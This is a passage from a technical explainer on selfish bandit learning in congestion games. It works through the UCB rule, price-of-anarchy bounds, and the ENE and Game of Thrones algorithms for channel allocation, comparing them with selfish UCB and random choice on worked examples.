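# Selfish bandit learning in congestion games: independent learners on shared resources compared with coordinated allocation

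## Bandit learners, congestion games and how loss is measured

In a congestion game, agents choose among shared resources, and each resource gets worse as more agents choose it. The agents might be drivers choosing roads, radio devices choosing channels or computing jobs choosing servers. A bandit algorithm is a rule for a single agent that must choose among options without knowing which gives the highest reward, and that learns only from the rewards of the options it tries. In selfish bandit learning, every agent in a congestion game runs a single-agent bandit algorithm on its own rewards and ignores the other agents. The best-known case uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule and is called selfish UCB or dUCB (for "distributed").

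Selfish learning is attractive because it requires so little. Besson and Kaufmann (2017), in *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited*, studied it for radio devices, which can run it without exchanging messages, sensing one another or knowing how many of them there are. The alternative is coordinated allocation, in which a central controller, or a protocol that all agents follow, assigns agents to resources for the common good. How much worse selfish learning does depends on how much sharing a resource reduces each agent's reward, what agents can observe, and whose loss one counts.

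### One agent: the bandit problem and the UCB rule

In a bandit problem, an agent picks one of K resources in each round. It receives a random reward from that resource, without knowing the reward's mean, and does not see what the other resources would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The earliest version of the problem, from 1933, concerned a doctor who treats patients one after another and observes how each responds to the treatment given.

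Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, describe how an agent must balance exploration (trying resources to learn their value) and exploitation (using the one that seems best so far). An agent that keeps exploring at random forever wastes a constant share of its rounds. An agent that tries each resource once and then settles may choose a worse one because it happened to give a high reward on that try, and it then loses reward in every later round. Regret measures this loss as the expected reward from always using the best resource, minus the reward the agent received. In both cases regret grows linearly, so doubling the number of rounds doubles the loss. Under a good rule, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and the average loss per round approaches zero.

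UCB computes an index for each resource and picks the resource with the highest one:

index = average reward so far + √( log t / 2n )

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried that resource, and log is the natural logarithm. The square root is an uncertainty bonus, which is large for a resource the agent has hardly tried and shrinks with each try. It grows slowly while the agent uses other resources, because log t keeps increasing.

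Suppose that after 1,000 rounds an agent has used resource A nearly all the time, with an average reward of 0.7, and resource B ten times, with an average of 0.3. The bonus is 0.06 for A and 0.59 for B, so B has the higher index, 0.89 against 0.76, and the agent tries B again. If B's average stays at 0.3, its index falls below A's once the agent has tried it 17 times. After a million rounds, this takes 43 tries. Playing a thousand times as long therefore adds only 26 tries of the worse resource, which illustrates logarithmic regret.

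Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that no rule can make regret grow slower than logarithmically on every problem. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved that simple rules achieve logarithmic regret after any number of rounds, for all reward distributions with bounded support. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the bonus in their original rule, UCB1, as √(2 log t / n). This is twice the bonus above, which Besson and Kaufmann use. They note that proofs for the smaller bonus usually replace log t with something slightly larger.

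The guarantee assumes that every reward from a resource is an independent draw from the same distribution. The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from the true mean. For n draws between 0 and 1, the chance that the average falls below the mean by more than the bonus is at most 1/t. The index is therefore almost always above the true mean, so when the agent neglects a resource, it is almost always because the resource's mean is too low.

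When other agents are learning too, an agent's rewards are no longer independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Suppose an agent has had a channel to itself for 500 rounds at a reward of 0.8, and knows another channel that would pay 0.6. Three more agents then settle on its channel, and an equal split cuts its reward to 0.2. Because its average still includes the first 500 rounds, the agent needs another 250 rounds at 0.2 before the average falls to 0.6 and it leaves, ignoring exploration bonuses. The rewards aren't independent either, because the newcomers' choices depend on their past rewards, which depended on where this agent was. Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, describe such an agent's environment as nonstationary, and Besson and Kaufmann concede that the feedback in selfish UCB is "far from being i.i.d."

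Some bandit algorithms are designed for rewards that follow no fixed distribution. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) describes the adversarial bandit problem, in which the agent has to learn against any possible sequence of rewards, including one that an opponent designs to hurt it. In theory, algorithms for this problem suit a crowd of learners better than UCB does. However, they protect the agent that runs them, which does not necessarily protect the group.

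### Several agents: congestion games

Rosenthal (1973) introduced congestion games in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*. Each of N agents picks one of K resources or, in the general form, a set of them, such as the roads along a route. The load of a resource is the number of agents using it. Each resource has a cost that depends only on its load, is the same for all its users, and does not fall as the load rises. An agent's total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources it uses.

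A Nash equilibrium is a joint choice that no agent can improve for itself by changing alone. It is pure if each agent makes a definite choice, and mixed if agents choose with probabilities. Many games have no pure equilibrium at all. Congestion games always have one, and the reason is a single number, Rosenthal's potential, which one can compute for any joint choice. For each resource, add up its cost at load 1, at load 2, and so on up to its actual load; then add the results for all resources:

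Φ = Σₖ [ cₖ(1) + cₖ(2) + … + cₖ(load of k) ]

When one agent moves from resource j to resource k, the sum for j loses its last term, which equals the agent's cost before the move. The sum for k gains a new last term, which equals the agent's cost after the move. So the potential changes by exactly as much as the agent's own cost.

Suppose three agents share two identical links, and the cost of using a link equals its load. If all three choose the same link, each has a cost of 3, and the potential is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If one agent moves to the empty link, its cost falls from 3 to 1, and the potential also falls by 2, to (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. This 2-1 split is an equilibrium because no agent can lower its cost by moving. An agent on the fuller link, for example, would still have a cost of 2.

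The same argument works for any congestion game. Each move that strictly benefits the mover lowers the potential, and the number of joint choices is finite, so every sequence of such moves ends, a result restated in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026). The sequence can only end at an equilibrium.

The argument covers moves by one agent at a time, but bandit learners choose simultaneously and from noisy estimates. If all three agents on the crowded link switch to the empty one together, the split goes from 3-0 to 0-3 and congestion is no better. Even with full feedback, a standard learning rule can cycle or become chaotic in a congestion game with only two agents, according to a 2017 result by Palaiopanos and others that Michou and colleagues cite.

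The other limit is that the potential is not the total cost. In the example, the total cost falls from 9 to 5, twice as much as the potential, because the potential falls only by the mover's own saving, while the total also includes the savings of the two agents left behind. The selfish move lowers the total cost here, but in other cases a selfish move can raise it.

### What sharing costs

Bandit papers mostly use rewards instead of costs, and they differ considerably in how they model the reward when several agents choose the same resource.

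In Besson and Kaufmann's collision model, an agent receives the reward of its resource if it is alone there, and all agents that share a resource receive zero, as when two radio messages on one channel destroy each other. This model normally assumes no more agents than resources (N ≤ K). If each resource is equally good for every agent, the best allocation puts one agent on each of the N best resources.

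Boyarski, Leshem and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Distributed learning in congested environments with partial information*, study a milder case with many more agents than resources. Agents on the same channel take turns, so each receives the channel's value divided by the load. If all agents value the channel alike, its total output is then the same for one user as for ten. An agent that joins an occupied channel adds nothing to the total, and its whole reward comes out of the pockets of those already there. The best allocation only has to leave no useful channel empty. (Boyarski and colleagues also let values differ between agents, in which case it matters who goes where.)

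Servers can often run several jobs at once, so some models give each resource a capacity. In *Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits with Finite Shareable Resources Arms* (2022), a resource with capacity m yields a reward per unit multiplied by the smaller of its load and m. Agents beyond the capacity neither add to the total nor reduce it. The best allocation fills the resource with the highest reward per unit up to its capacity, then the next highest, until every agent has a place. *Meet Me at the Arm* (2025) uses a harsher rule, under which all agents on a resource get nothing if the load exceeds the capacity.

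The table gives the total reward from one resource that pays 1 to an agent using it alone.

| Load | Collision | Equal split | Capacity 2 | Capacity 2, harsh overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With a capacity of one, the mild rule gives the same totals as equal splitting, and the harsh rule is the collision model. If all agents value resources alike and those on the same resource are treated alike, each of these rules gives a congestion game as defined above. Cui and colleagues define the potential for this reward form by summing rewards instead of costs, and self-interested moves increase that sum.

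### What agents observe

Under no-sensing, the least informative kind of feedback, an agent sees only its own reward. In the collision model, a reward of zero may then mean a bad channel or a collision with another agent. A device whose messages get through half the time could be alone on a channel that works half the time, or sharing a perfect channel with a device that uses it in half the rounds. These cases call for opposite responses, but the device cannot distinguish them from its rewards alone. Boursier and Perchet connect this setting to cheap networked devices, which learn only whether an acknowledgement came back. The ambiguity is worst with all-or-nothing rewards. Besson and Kaufmann remark that if a working channel always gave a reward above zero, a zero would reveal a collision.

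Boursier and Perchet list settings for the collision model in which the agent sees more than its reward. With collision sensing, it also sees whether it collided. With statistic sensing, it sees its reward and the state of the channel, like a radio that listens for a licensed user before transmitting. With full sensing, it sees both the state of the channel and whether it collided.

Work on routing uses other terms for feedback. Under bandit feedback, a driver learns only the total time of the trip. Under semi-bandit feedback, the driver learns the delay on each road taken but nothing about the other roads. The two are the same for an agent that uses a single resource. Michou and colleagues also let the agent see the loads on the resources it chose. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues, 2023) uses "full information" to mean that agents know one another's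 choices. An agent that also knows the cost functions can then work out what every alternative would have cost. It no longer needs to explore, but the other agents still keep changing their choices.

### Welfare, regret and the price of anarchy

Welfare is the sum of all agents' rewards in a round. Write W* for the highest expected welfare that any joint allocation can reach. System regret over T rounds, in the definition of Boyarski and colleagues, is

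system regret = T · W* − expected total welfare over the T rounds

For the collision model, Besson and Kaufmann split the loss into three parts: rounds that agents spend on resources outside the N best, rounds in which the N best go unused, and rewards lost to collisions. The benchmark W* can be hard to compute. In *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet (2026) proved that finding the best allocation is NP-hard when each agent is active only some of the time, with its own probability, so no known method is fast in every case.

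An agent's individual regret is the reward it would have earned from the best single fixed choice in hindsight, given what the others did, minus the reward it did earn. An algorithm is "no-regret" if this quantity grows more slowly than the number of rounds T whatever the others do, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. The comparison keeps the others' choices fixed, although in a real game they would have reacted to the agent's different choices.

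The price of anarchy, which does not account for learning, is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. When outcomes are measured in costs, it is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is as good as the best allocation.

Individual regret can be zero while system regret keeps growing, as in a game with two agents and two channels where agents on the same channel split its value equally. One channel is worth 1 and the other 0.4. An agent gets at least 0.5 on the good channel whatever the other does, so both go there and stay. Welfare is 1, but it would be 1.4 with one agent on each channel, so the price of anarchy is 1.4. Each agent's individual regret is zero because the best fixed choice in hindsight is the channel it used all along. System regret grows by 0.4 per round, reaching 400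 after 1,000 rounds. When an agent moves from the poor channel to the good one, its reward rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the potential rises from 1.4 to 1.5, as Rosenthal's argument requires, but welfare falls from 1.4 to 1. Both agents would do better if they took turns on the poor channel, since each would average 0.7 instead of 0.5.

The price of anarchy can be far worse. Arroues-Paykin and colleagues construct a case with N agents, each active in half the rounds at random, where agents who use the same resource at the same time get no reward. One resource has mean reward 1 and the other 4⁻ᴺ. All agents crowd onto the good resource, because even the slim chance of finding it free is worth more than the other resource. The price of anarchy is at least 2ᴺ⁻¹/N, which is above 51 for ten agents. The best equilibrium is no better than the worst, so steering agents towards a better one would not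 help. Arroues-Paykin and colleagues also show that the price of anarchy stays low when resources have similar means and the agents' total activity does not far exceed what the resources can carry, so the extreme case is a poor guide to a network of comparable channels.

Agents can also waste capacity while their individual regret is low. Suppose two agents share two perfect channels under the collision model, and each chooses a channel by flipping a fair coin in every round. Each succeeds half the time. Sticking to either channel would also have succeeded about half the time, because the other agent was away in about half the rounds, so individual regret is small, of the order of √T. Yet welfare averages 1 per round when 2 was available, so system regret grows by an average of 1 per round. The coin flips form a mixed equilibrium with half the welfare of the pure equilibria, in which each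 agent has its own channel. This is why Boursier and Perchet warn that agents cannot minimise their individual regret without regard to the others.

No-regret play doesn't always lead to the kind of equilibrium defined above. Panageas and colleagues note that it guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser condition under which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but the condition also allows some play in which an agent makes choices that are worse for it than some alternative, whatever the others do. For some classes of games, there are bounds on how much welfare no-regret play can lose, but they don't rule out a loss.

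### Two sources of loss

The two-channel examples lose welfare for different reasons, and one can separate the reasons with a line of arithmetic. Let W be the average welfare per round that the learners achieve, and Wₑ the welfare of the best pure equilibrium. Then

W* − W = (W* − Wₑ) + (Wₑ − W)

The first bracket is waste at the equilibrium itself. Agents that knew every value exactly and had finished learning would still incur it, because each one does the best it can for itself. In the equal-split example, it accounts for the whole loss of 0.4. Reducing it requires a change in the agents' incentives or an agreement to act against those incentives, so longer training or a better algorithm does not help.

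The second bracket is the shortfall from learning that fails to reach a good equilibrium, whether the agents keep switching, settle on a worse equilibrium, or get stuck outside equilibrium. It accounts for all of the loss in the coin-flipping example. More generally, the collision model isolates this shortfall when N ≤ K and all agents value the resources alike. A colliding agent gets nothing while some resource stands empty, so it can gain by moving there. An agent outside the N best resources can gain by moving to one of them that is free. Every pure equilibrium is therefore the best allocation, and any lasting loss must come from the learning.

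When agents on the same channel split its value equally, the second bracket can be negative. Two agents that choose at random between channels worth 1 and 0.4 get an average total welfare of 1.05, slightly more than the 1 they get once both have learned to choose the more valuable channel.

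## Four agents on two channels: selfish UCB does worse than random choice

Four agents that run selfish UCB on two shared channels can do worse as a group than if they chose channels at random. Boyarski and colleagues reported this result from simulations in a 2021 preprint, published in *Automatica* in 2024. Agents on the same channel split its value equally, and each agent observes only a noisy measurement of its own share, with a noise variance of 0.1. They also tested their own algorithm, Estimate, Negotiate, Exploit (ENE), which agents run without exchanging messages.

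The selfish baseline, dUCB, comes from Besson and Kaufmann, who call it Selfish. It is different from dUCB4, an algorithm by Kalathil, Nayyar and Jain. Agents running dUCB4 exchange messages to auction the channels, and with this coordination their system regret grows only slightly faster than (log T)². Results for dUCB4 therefore don't apply to agents that ignore one another.

### A strong channel and a weak one

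In the first test, the strong channel is worth 1 to every agent and the weak channel 0.24. When all four agents use the strong channel, each receives 0.25. An agent that moves to the weak channel receives at most 0.24, and less if it shares that channel. The strong channel is therefore a dominant choice, because it gives a higher reward whatever the other agents do, and agents that learn their rewards correctly all end up on it.

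Welfare is then 1, because the weak channel stands empty. The best possible welfare is 1.24, and 14 of the 16 ways to place four agents on two channels reach it because they use both channels. Agents that choose at random leave any given channel empty in one round out of 16, so their welfare averages 15/16 of 1.24, or 1.1625. System regret therefore grows by 0.24 per round for selfish agents that have finished learning, and by an average of 0.0775 for random ones. Boyarski and colleagues plotted one run of this example, in which the regret of both baselines grew linearly.

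Welfare falls as the selfish agents learn. When the other three agents are on the strong channel, it gives the fourth only 0.01 more than the weak channel would. With the uncertainty bonus given earlier, a UCB agent must try the weak channel about 5,000 × log t times, where t is the number of rounds so far, before it mostly stops using it. After 10,000 rounds, that is 46,000 tries, more than the number of rounds played, so the agents cannot all have settled on the strong channel yet. An agent that tries the weak channel while the others use the strong one adds 0.24 to total welfare. After nine billion rounds, about the length of the simulated run, the required number of tries is 115,000, a negligible share of the agent's time.

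The ranking also depends on the weak channel being worth slightly less than a quarter of the strong one. The table gives welfare per round for other values of the weak channel.

| Value of the weak channel | Best allocation | Selfish equilibrium | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 0.24 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 0.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
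| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.41 |

If the weak channel is worth 0.26, an agent does better alone on it than with a quarter of the strong one, so one agent moves. The other three get a third of the strong channel each, and the equilibrium is now the best allocation. Random choice beats the selfish equilibrium only if the weak channel is worth between 1/15 (about 0.067) and 0.25. The example's value of 0.24 is near the top of that range, where selfish agents lose the most, so the example shows that they can do worse than random choice but is a poor guide to how often they do.

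### How much selfish agents can lose when they share equally

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out the largest possible loss when all agents value the resources alike. They had in mind, among other cases, video creators who split the audience for whatever topic they choose. Goemans, Li and Thottan (2006), in *Market sharing games applied to content distribution in ad hoc networks*, used a related game for mobile subscribers who store popular data items for others nearby. The price of anarchy in Xu and colleagues' model is at most

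(N + min(K, N) − 1) / N

and some games come as close to this as one likes. For four agents and two channels the limit is 1.25, so the example above, at 1.24, is almost as bad as such a game can be.

At equilibrium, the worst-off agent gets at most the average, Wₑ/N, where Wₑ is the total welfare. If an unused resource were worth more than that, this agent would move to it, so each unused resource is worth at most Wₑ/N. The best allocation uses at most min(K, N) resources, and the equilibrium uses at least one of them. The best allocation can therefore add at most min(K, N) − 1 resources, each worth at most Wₑ/N, which gives the bound.

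With at least as many resources as agents, the bound becomes 2 − 1/N. An example that nearly reaches it has one resource worth 1 and N − 1 others each worth just under 1/N. All agents choose the first resource, for a total welfare of 1, while one agent on each resource would yield almost 1 + (N − 1)/N. With four agents and channels worth 1, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, selfish agents get 1 out of a possible 1.72.

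If there are many more agents than resources, the bound falls towards 1. For 16 agents on two channels it is 1.0625, because all 16 agents ignore a channel only if it is worth less than a sixteenth of the other. Boyarski and colleagues designed ENE for this crowded setting. If all agents value the channels alike, ENE can gain very little here, and even random choice almost never leaves a channel empty.

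The ratio stays below 2 for any number of agents and resources. This is a special case of a general result about valid utility games in Vetta's *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* (2002). In these games, each agent's reward is at least the welfare its presence adds, and the rewards together do not exceed total welfare. Vetta also required welfare to be submodular, which means that an extra agent adds less when more agents are already there. According to *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016), Vetta showed that every Nash equilibrium then reaches at least half of the best possible welfare, up to an additive term that depends on the welfare function. The term disappears if an extra agent never lowers welfare, which is true with equal sharing and common values.

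The factor of two arises because the resources in the best allocation fall into two groups, each worth at most Wₑ in total. The first group contains the resources left empty at the equilibrium. The best allocation assigns an agent to each of these, and that agent could move there and have the resource to itself. Since it has no incentive to move, its equilibrium reward is at least the resource's value. Summing over these agents shows that the empty resources are worth at most Wₑ. The second group contains the resources already in use at the equilibrium, so their total value is also at most Wₑ.

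Equilibria in which agents randomise can be even worse. Xu and colleagues proved that if all agents randomise in the same way, an equilibrium never gives more welfare than the pure one. In their example, three agents share resources worth 1, 0.6 and 0.48. The pure equilibrium gives a welfare of 1.6 and the randomised one about 1.38. Uniform random choice, which is not an equilibrium, would give 1.46.

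All these bounds assume that agents value the resources alike, but the model of Boyarski and colleagues allows their values to differ. Suppose the strong channel is worth 1 to one agent and 0.01 to the other three, while the weak channel is worth nothing to the first agent and 0.002 to the others. Everyone still chooses the strong channel, since a quarter of 0.01 is more than 0.002, and welfare is about 0.26. If the other three moved to the weak channel, welfare would be 1.002, nearly four times as much. With smaller values for these three, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to N. It cannot exceed N, because each agent could move to the resource it has in the best allocation and get at least 1/N of that resource's value, even if everyone else were there.

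### Fifty random sets of values

The second test gives each agent its own channel values. Boyarski and colleagues drew them at random 50 times, between 0.8 and 1 for the strong channel and between 0 and 0.2 for the weak one. They scored each method by its efficiency:

efficiency = (average welfare − worst welfare) / (best welfare − worst welfare)

The worst welfare is the lowest that any allocation gives, so the worst allocation scores 0 and the best scores 1. This scale makes poor methods look respectable. In the first example, where the worst allocation puts all four agents on the weak channel, the selfish equilibrium scores 0.76 even though it wastes one channel completely.

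ENE reached 93%, random choice 85% and selfish UCB 82%. A rough calculation suggests that selfish UCB fell behind because of the agents' incentives, not because it learned badly. Although the agents' values differ, the strong channel is again dominant for every agent in every draw, because a quarter of it is worth at least 0.2 and the weak channel is never worth more than 0.2. If all four agents learned perfectly, they would all use the strong channel, for an average welfare of 0.9. The worst allocation averages 0.1, and the best averages about 1.09 because it uses both channels and sends each agent where its value is relatively high. On a scale from the worst allocation to the best, putting everyone on the strong channel should therefore score about 0.8/0.99, or 81%. Random choice, with an average welfare of 0.94, should score about 85%.

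The measured scores are within about a point of these figures, so the selfish agents performed almost exactly as perfectly informed selfish agents would. The loss is therefore almost entirely waste at the equilibrium, in the sense used earlier, and hardly any of it comes from poor learning.

An allocation picked uniformly at random from the 14 that leave neither channel empty would have an average welfare of 1.0, an efficiency of about 0.91. Most of ENE's lead over selfish UCB can therefore come from keeping both channels in use. Learning which agent belongs on which channel, the hard part of the problem, can account for at most a couple of percentage points of efficiency.

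Since incentives cause the loss, a designer who controls the agents could change what they maximise. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) describes the usual way to do this for wind turbines, which take wind from one another. Each turbine is credited only with what it adds to total output. On the two channels, an agent sharing the strong channel would get no credit, because the channel would be in use without it, and moving to the empty weak channel would get it 0.24. Every equilibrium would then use both channels. But each agent would have to know what the others could achieve without it, and the paper points out that nobody understands the airflow between turbines well enough to calculate this. Marden and colleagues found a rule that needs only each agent's own rewards, and ENE builds on it.

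### How agents running ENE infer what they cannot see

ENE divides time into epochs, each with an estimation, a negotiation and an exploitation phase. The agents send no messages, but their allocation is coordinated because they all follow the same schedule.

In the estimation phase, all agents use the first channel together for a number of rounds, then all use the second, and so on. Each agent thereby learns what every channel pays it at full load, which is the channel's value divided by N. To recover the value itself, the agent needs N, which nobody has told it. So the phase ends with a block of rounds in which each agent uses the first channel with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays idle. An agent that is active then has fewer rivals on average, and its average reward rises by a factor

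r = 2(1 − 2⁻ᴺ), which gives N = −log₂(1 − r/2)

On the strong channel of the first example, an agent averages 0.25 when everyone is present and 0.469 in the half-empty rounds. The ratio is 1.875, so the formula gives N = 4. The agent multiplies its full-load reward by four to find that the channel is worth 1 to it, and can then divide that value by any load to get its reward at that load.

This trick works badly for larger groups. The ratio is 1.99997 for 16 agents and 1.99998 for 17. Each additional agent halves the difference that the agents must detect, so they need at least four times as many samples.

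During the negotiation phase, an agent stays on the same channel for a whole block of rounds, averages its rewards and picks the load, or number of agents on the channel, that best fits the average. If the average reward is about 0.34 on a channel with value 1, the agent infers that three agents are on it. The load is harder to estimate on crowded channels with low values. On a channel with value 0.24, the expected reward per agent is 0.08 with three agents and 0.06 with four, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. It takes about 1,000 rounds to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.01, half the difference between those rewards. In the first test, blocks lasted 500 rounds in the first epoch and nearly 11,000 in the tenth.

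### Content and discontent agents

ENE takes its method of negotiation from Marden and colleagues. Each agent is in one of two moods, content or discontent, and all start discontent. After every block, it follows these rules:

- A discontent agent picks its next channel at random, with equal chances.
- A content agent stays on its channel, except for a tiny probability εᶜ of trying another. Here ε is a small number, and the exponent c has to be at least N.
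- A content agent whose channel and reward have not changed remains content.
- Otherwise, the agent draws a new mood. It becomes content with probability ε raised to the power (highest possible reward − its own reward).

With ε = 0.01 and a highest possible reward of 1, an agent that receives 0.5 has a 10% probability of becoming content. At 0.25 the probability is about 3%, and at 0.08 it is 1.4%. Each agent considers only its own reward, but their combined reactions favour high welfare. The probability that all N agents accept an allocation in the same block is the product of their individual probabilities. Multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, so this product is ε raised to the power of N minus the allocation's welfare. In the first example, the probability that all four agents accept an allocation with welfare 1.24 is 0.01^2.76, or three in a million. For all four agents on the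 strong channel, it is 0.01³, or one in a million.

When all agents are content, they leave their allocation only if one of them experiments, which happens with probability εᶜ whatever the allocation. The agents therefore stay about equally long in good and bad allocations, but they enter good ones more readily. Marden and colleagues proved that as ε approaches zero, the only states that keep a positive share of the time are those in which all agents are content and welfare is at its maximum. The exponent c has to be large so that the last agents have time to settle before a content agent experiments.

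The best allocation need not be an equilibrium. Marden and colleagues show this with a two-agent prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 1/2 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2/3 and leaves the other with nothing. Defection is dominant, yet mutual cooperation is the only outcome that survives as ε goes to zero. At ε = 0.01 the preference is mild, with the agents about 4.6 times as likely to accept mutual cooperation as any of the other three outcomes.

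The proof requires the game to be interdependent, which means that for any allocation and any division of the agents into two groups, each group can change the reward of at least one agent in the other. Otherwise, some agents could stay content in a bad allocation while the rest never settled. Marden and colleagues give a two-agent game in which the first agent affects the second but not the reverse. The first agent settles on what suits it best, at the second's expense, and an inefficient outcome persists. Equal sharing normally satisfies the condition, because an agent that joins or leaves a channel changes the share of everyone on it.

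The collision model does not satisfy this condition, because two agents that collide receive nothing, whatever agents on other channels do. *Game of Thrones* (Bistritz and Leshem, 2018) solved this problem before Boyarski and colleagues took up equal sharing. In its version, an agent that receives zero always becomes discontent. It then keeps switching channels and colliding with content agents, which makes them discontent too, until every agent has a separate channel. The title refers to musical chairs. When all agents value the channels alike, each can take any free channel among the best N, but when their values differ, each has to find its "throne", the channel it has in the best allocation.

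Game of Thrones has the same three phases as ENE, except that agents explore by choosing channels at random, and it needs at least as many channels as agents. In the first version of the work, *Distributed Multi-Player Bandits*, Bistritz and Leshem proved that system regret grows only slightly faster than (log T)². Game of Thrones was the first algorithm with such a guarantee for agents that value channels differently and cannot communicate. The extended version brought the bound close to log T, the slowest growth possible, partly by having agents pool results from the latest half of the negotiation phases instead of using only the most recent one.

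### Exploitation phases that double in length

When a negotiation phase ends, each agent running ENE moves to the channel it visited most often in the later part of the phase. It stays there for the exploitation phase, which lasts a number of rounds proportional to 2ʲ in epoch j. Since the exploitation phases double in length each epoch, T rounds contain at most about log₂ T epochs. The estimation and negotiation phases also grow, but only as a power of j.

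Boyarski and colleagues proved that if ε is small enough, system regret is at most of order

(log T)^(3+δ)

where δ is a setting between 0 and 1 that governs the length of the negotiation phases. The proof counts every round of estimation and negotiation as a complete loss, and these losses add up to the bound. It then shows that the chance of choosing a wrong allocation in epoch j shrinks faster than 2ʲ grows. Long exploitation phases therefore add only a bounded expected loss each. Boyarski and colleagues believe that the techniques of Game of Thrones would reduce the exponent to 2 + δ.

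A slowly growing bound can still allow a large loss for a long time. With the settings Boyarski and colleagues report for the first test, the phase-length formulas give almost nine billion rounds for ten epochs. Negotiation takes about 3.8 billion rounds, and the last exploitation phase alone takes 2.6 billion. If a round took a millisecond, the run would last more than three months. Random choice needs no preparation and gets 94% of the best welfare in that example.

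### Sixteen agents

The time agents need to settle can grow as fast as Kᴺ, and Boyarski and colleagues have no explicit bound on it. Sixteen agents on two channels have 2³², or about four billion, combinations of channels and moods. For groups of this size, Boyarski and colleagues designed a faster version in which agents consider only blocks after which everyone was content.

Agents cannot see each other's moods, so they signal them through the load on the first channel. At the end of a block, all agents use that channel for a while. Then only the content agents use it again, while the discontent ones stay idle. If an agent's share rises the second time, at least one agent was discontent and the block does not count. With 16 agents, even one discontent agent raises the share from 1/16 to 1/15 of the channel's value. For the exploitation phase, each agent chooses the channel it used most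 often in the blocks that count.

They tested this version with 16 agents, two channels, one set of randomly chosen values and noise with a variance of 1. In 200 runs of 24 epochs each, the median regret grew roughly in proportion to log T, and the 90th percentile was of the same order of magnitude. This is encouraging for a problem of this size, but they report no results for selfish UCB or random choice, so we can't tell how much the agents gained over either.

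The test also used a c of 1.1, although ENE requires c to be at least N, so at least 16 here. The version tested is therefore a heuristic without the theoretical guarantee. Boyarski and colleagues probably chose the lower value because, with the test's ε of 0.001, a content agent would experiment with a probability of only 10⁻⁴⁸ per block at c = 16. At 1.1 it experiments about once in 2,000 blocks. They also don't report how well the agents estimated N, which is very hard to do from rewards at this size.

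### Conditions and ties

This method has requirements that selfish UCB does not. The agents must set c before they know N, and they must choose ε without knowing how far the best allocation is ahead of the second best, which determines how small ε must be. Boyarski and colleagues found that ε values between 0.001 and 0.1 worked well enough in practice. The agents must also keep a common clock, since the estimates are wrong if some of them start a phase late, and they must know that channels split their value equally.

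The best allocation must also be unique. Ties have probability zero if agents' values are drawn at random from a continuous range, but the first example has 14 tied optima. Ties can make the negotiation fail because each agent bases its final choice only on the channel it chose most often. Suppose three allocations each take up a third of the phase, and in each a different agent is alone on the weak channel. Every agent has then spent most of the phase on the strong channel, so all four choose it for the exploitation phase and welfare drops to 1.

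In the simulated run, this was unlikely because content agents almost never experimented. With ε = 0.01 and c = 4, a content agent experiments with a probability of one in a hundred million per block, and the ten negotiation phases together had only about half a million blocks. The chance of even one such experiment in the whole run was around 2%. Unless they misjudged a load, agents that had all become content stayed where they were until the phase ended. The run therefore hardly tested whether agents leave a bad allocation for a better one, which the theorem depends on.

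The tied optima also divide the reward among the agents very differently. Welfare is 1.24 both when three agents share the strong channel and when only one uses it. In the first case, those three get 0.33 each and the fourth gets 0.24. In the second, the agent on the strong channel gets 1 and the other three get 0.08 each. ENE ranks the two allocations equally. An agent on the weak channel could raise its own reward by moving to the strong one, from 0.24 to 0.25 in the first case and from 0.08 to 0.5 in the second. Either allocation therefore lasts only as long as the agents on the weak channel follow the protocol.

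## Selfish UCB when colliding messages are lost

With equal sharing, selfish agents can waste a channel even if they learn perfectly. In the collision model, agents on the same channel all receive nothing instead. As shown earlier, every pure equilibrium in this model is a best allocation if N ≤ K and all agents value the channels alike, so any lasting loss comes from learning.

Besson and Kaufmann study this case with all-or-nothing rewards. In each round, channel k is free of outside traffic with a fixed probability μₖ, its mean. A message gets through if the channel is free and no other agent uses it. With six agents and nine channels with means 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the best allocation uses the channels with means from 0.4 to 0.9 and has a welfare of 3.9. All 720 ways of assigning the six agents to those channels, one per channel, are equilibria. The agents could settle on any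 of these, but they cannot exchange messages, and a failed transmission does not reveal whether another agent caused it.

### An index that falls with every collision

Selfish UCB uses the single-agent index unchanged. A collision counts as a failed try, just like a busy channel, so the average no longer estimates the channel's mean. Besson and Kaufmann compare this selfish index with the ordinary one, which an agent could compute if it also saw whether the channel was free during its collisions:

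selfish index = ordinary index − (share of tries that collided) × (share of those collisions in which the channel was free)

The last factor estimates the channel's mean, since outside traffic does not depend on what the agents do. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.9 and 40% of an agent's tries there collide. The agent's average there is about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, so a channel with a mean of 0.6 that nobody else uses looks better.

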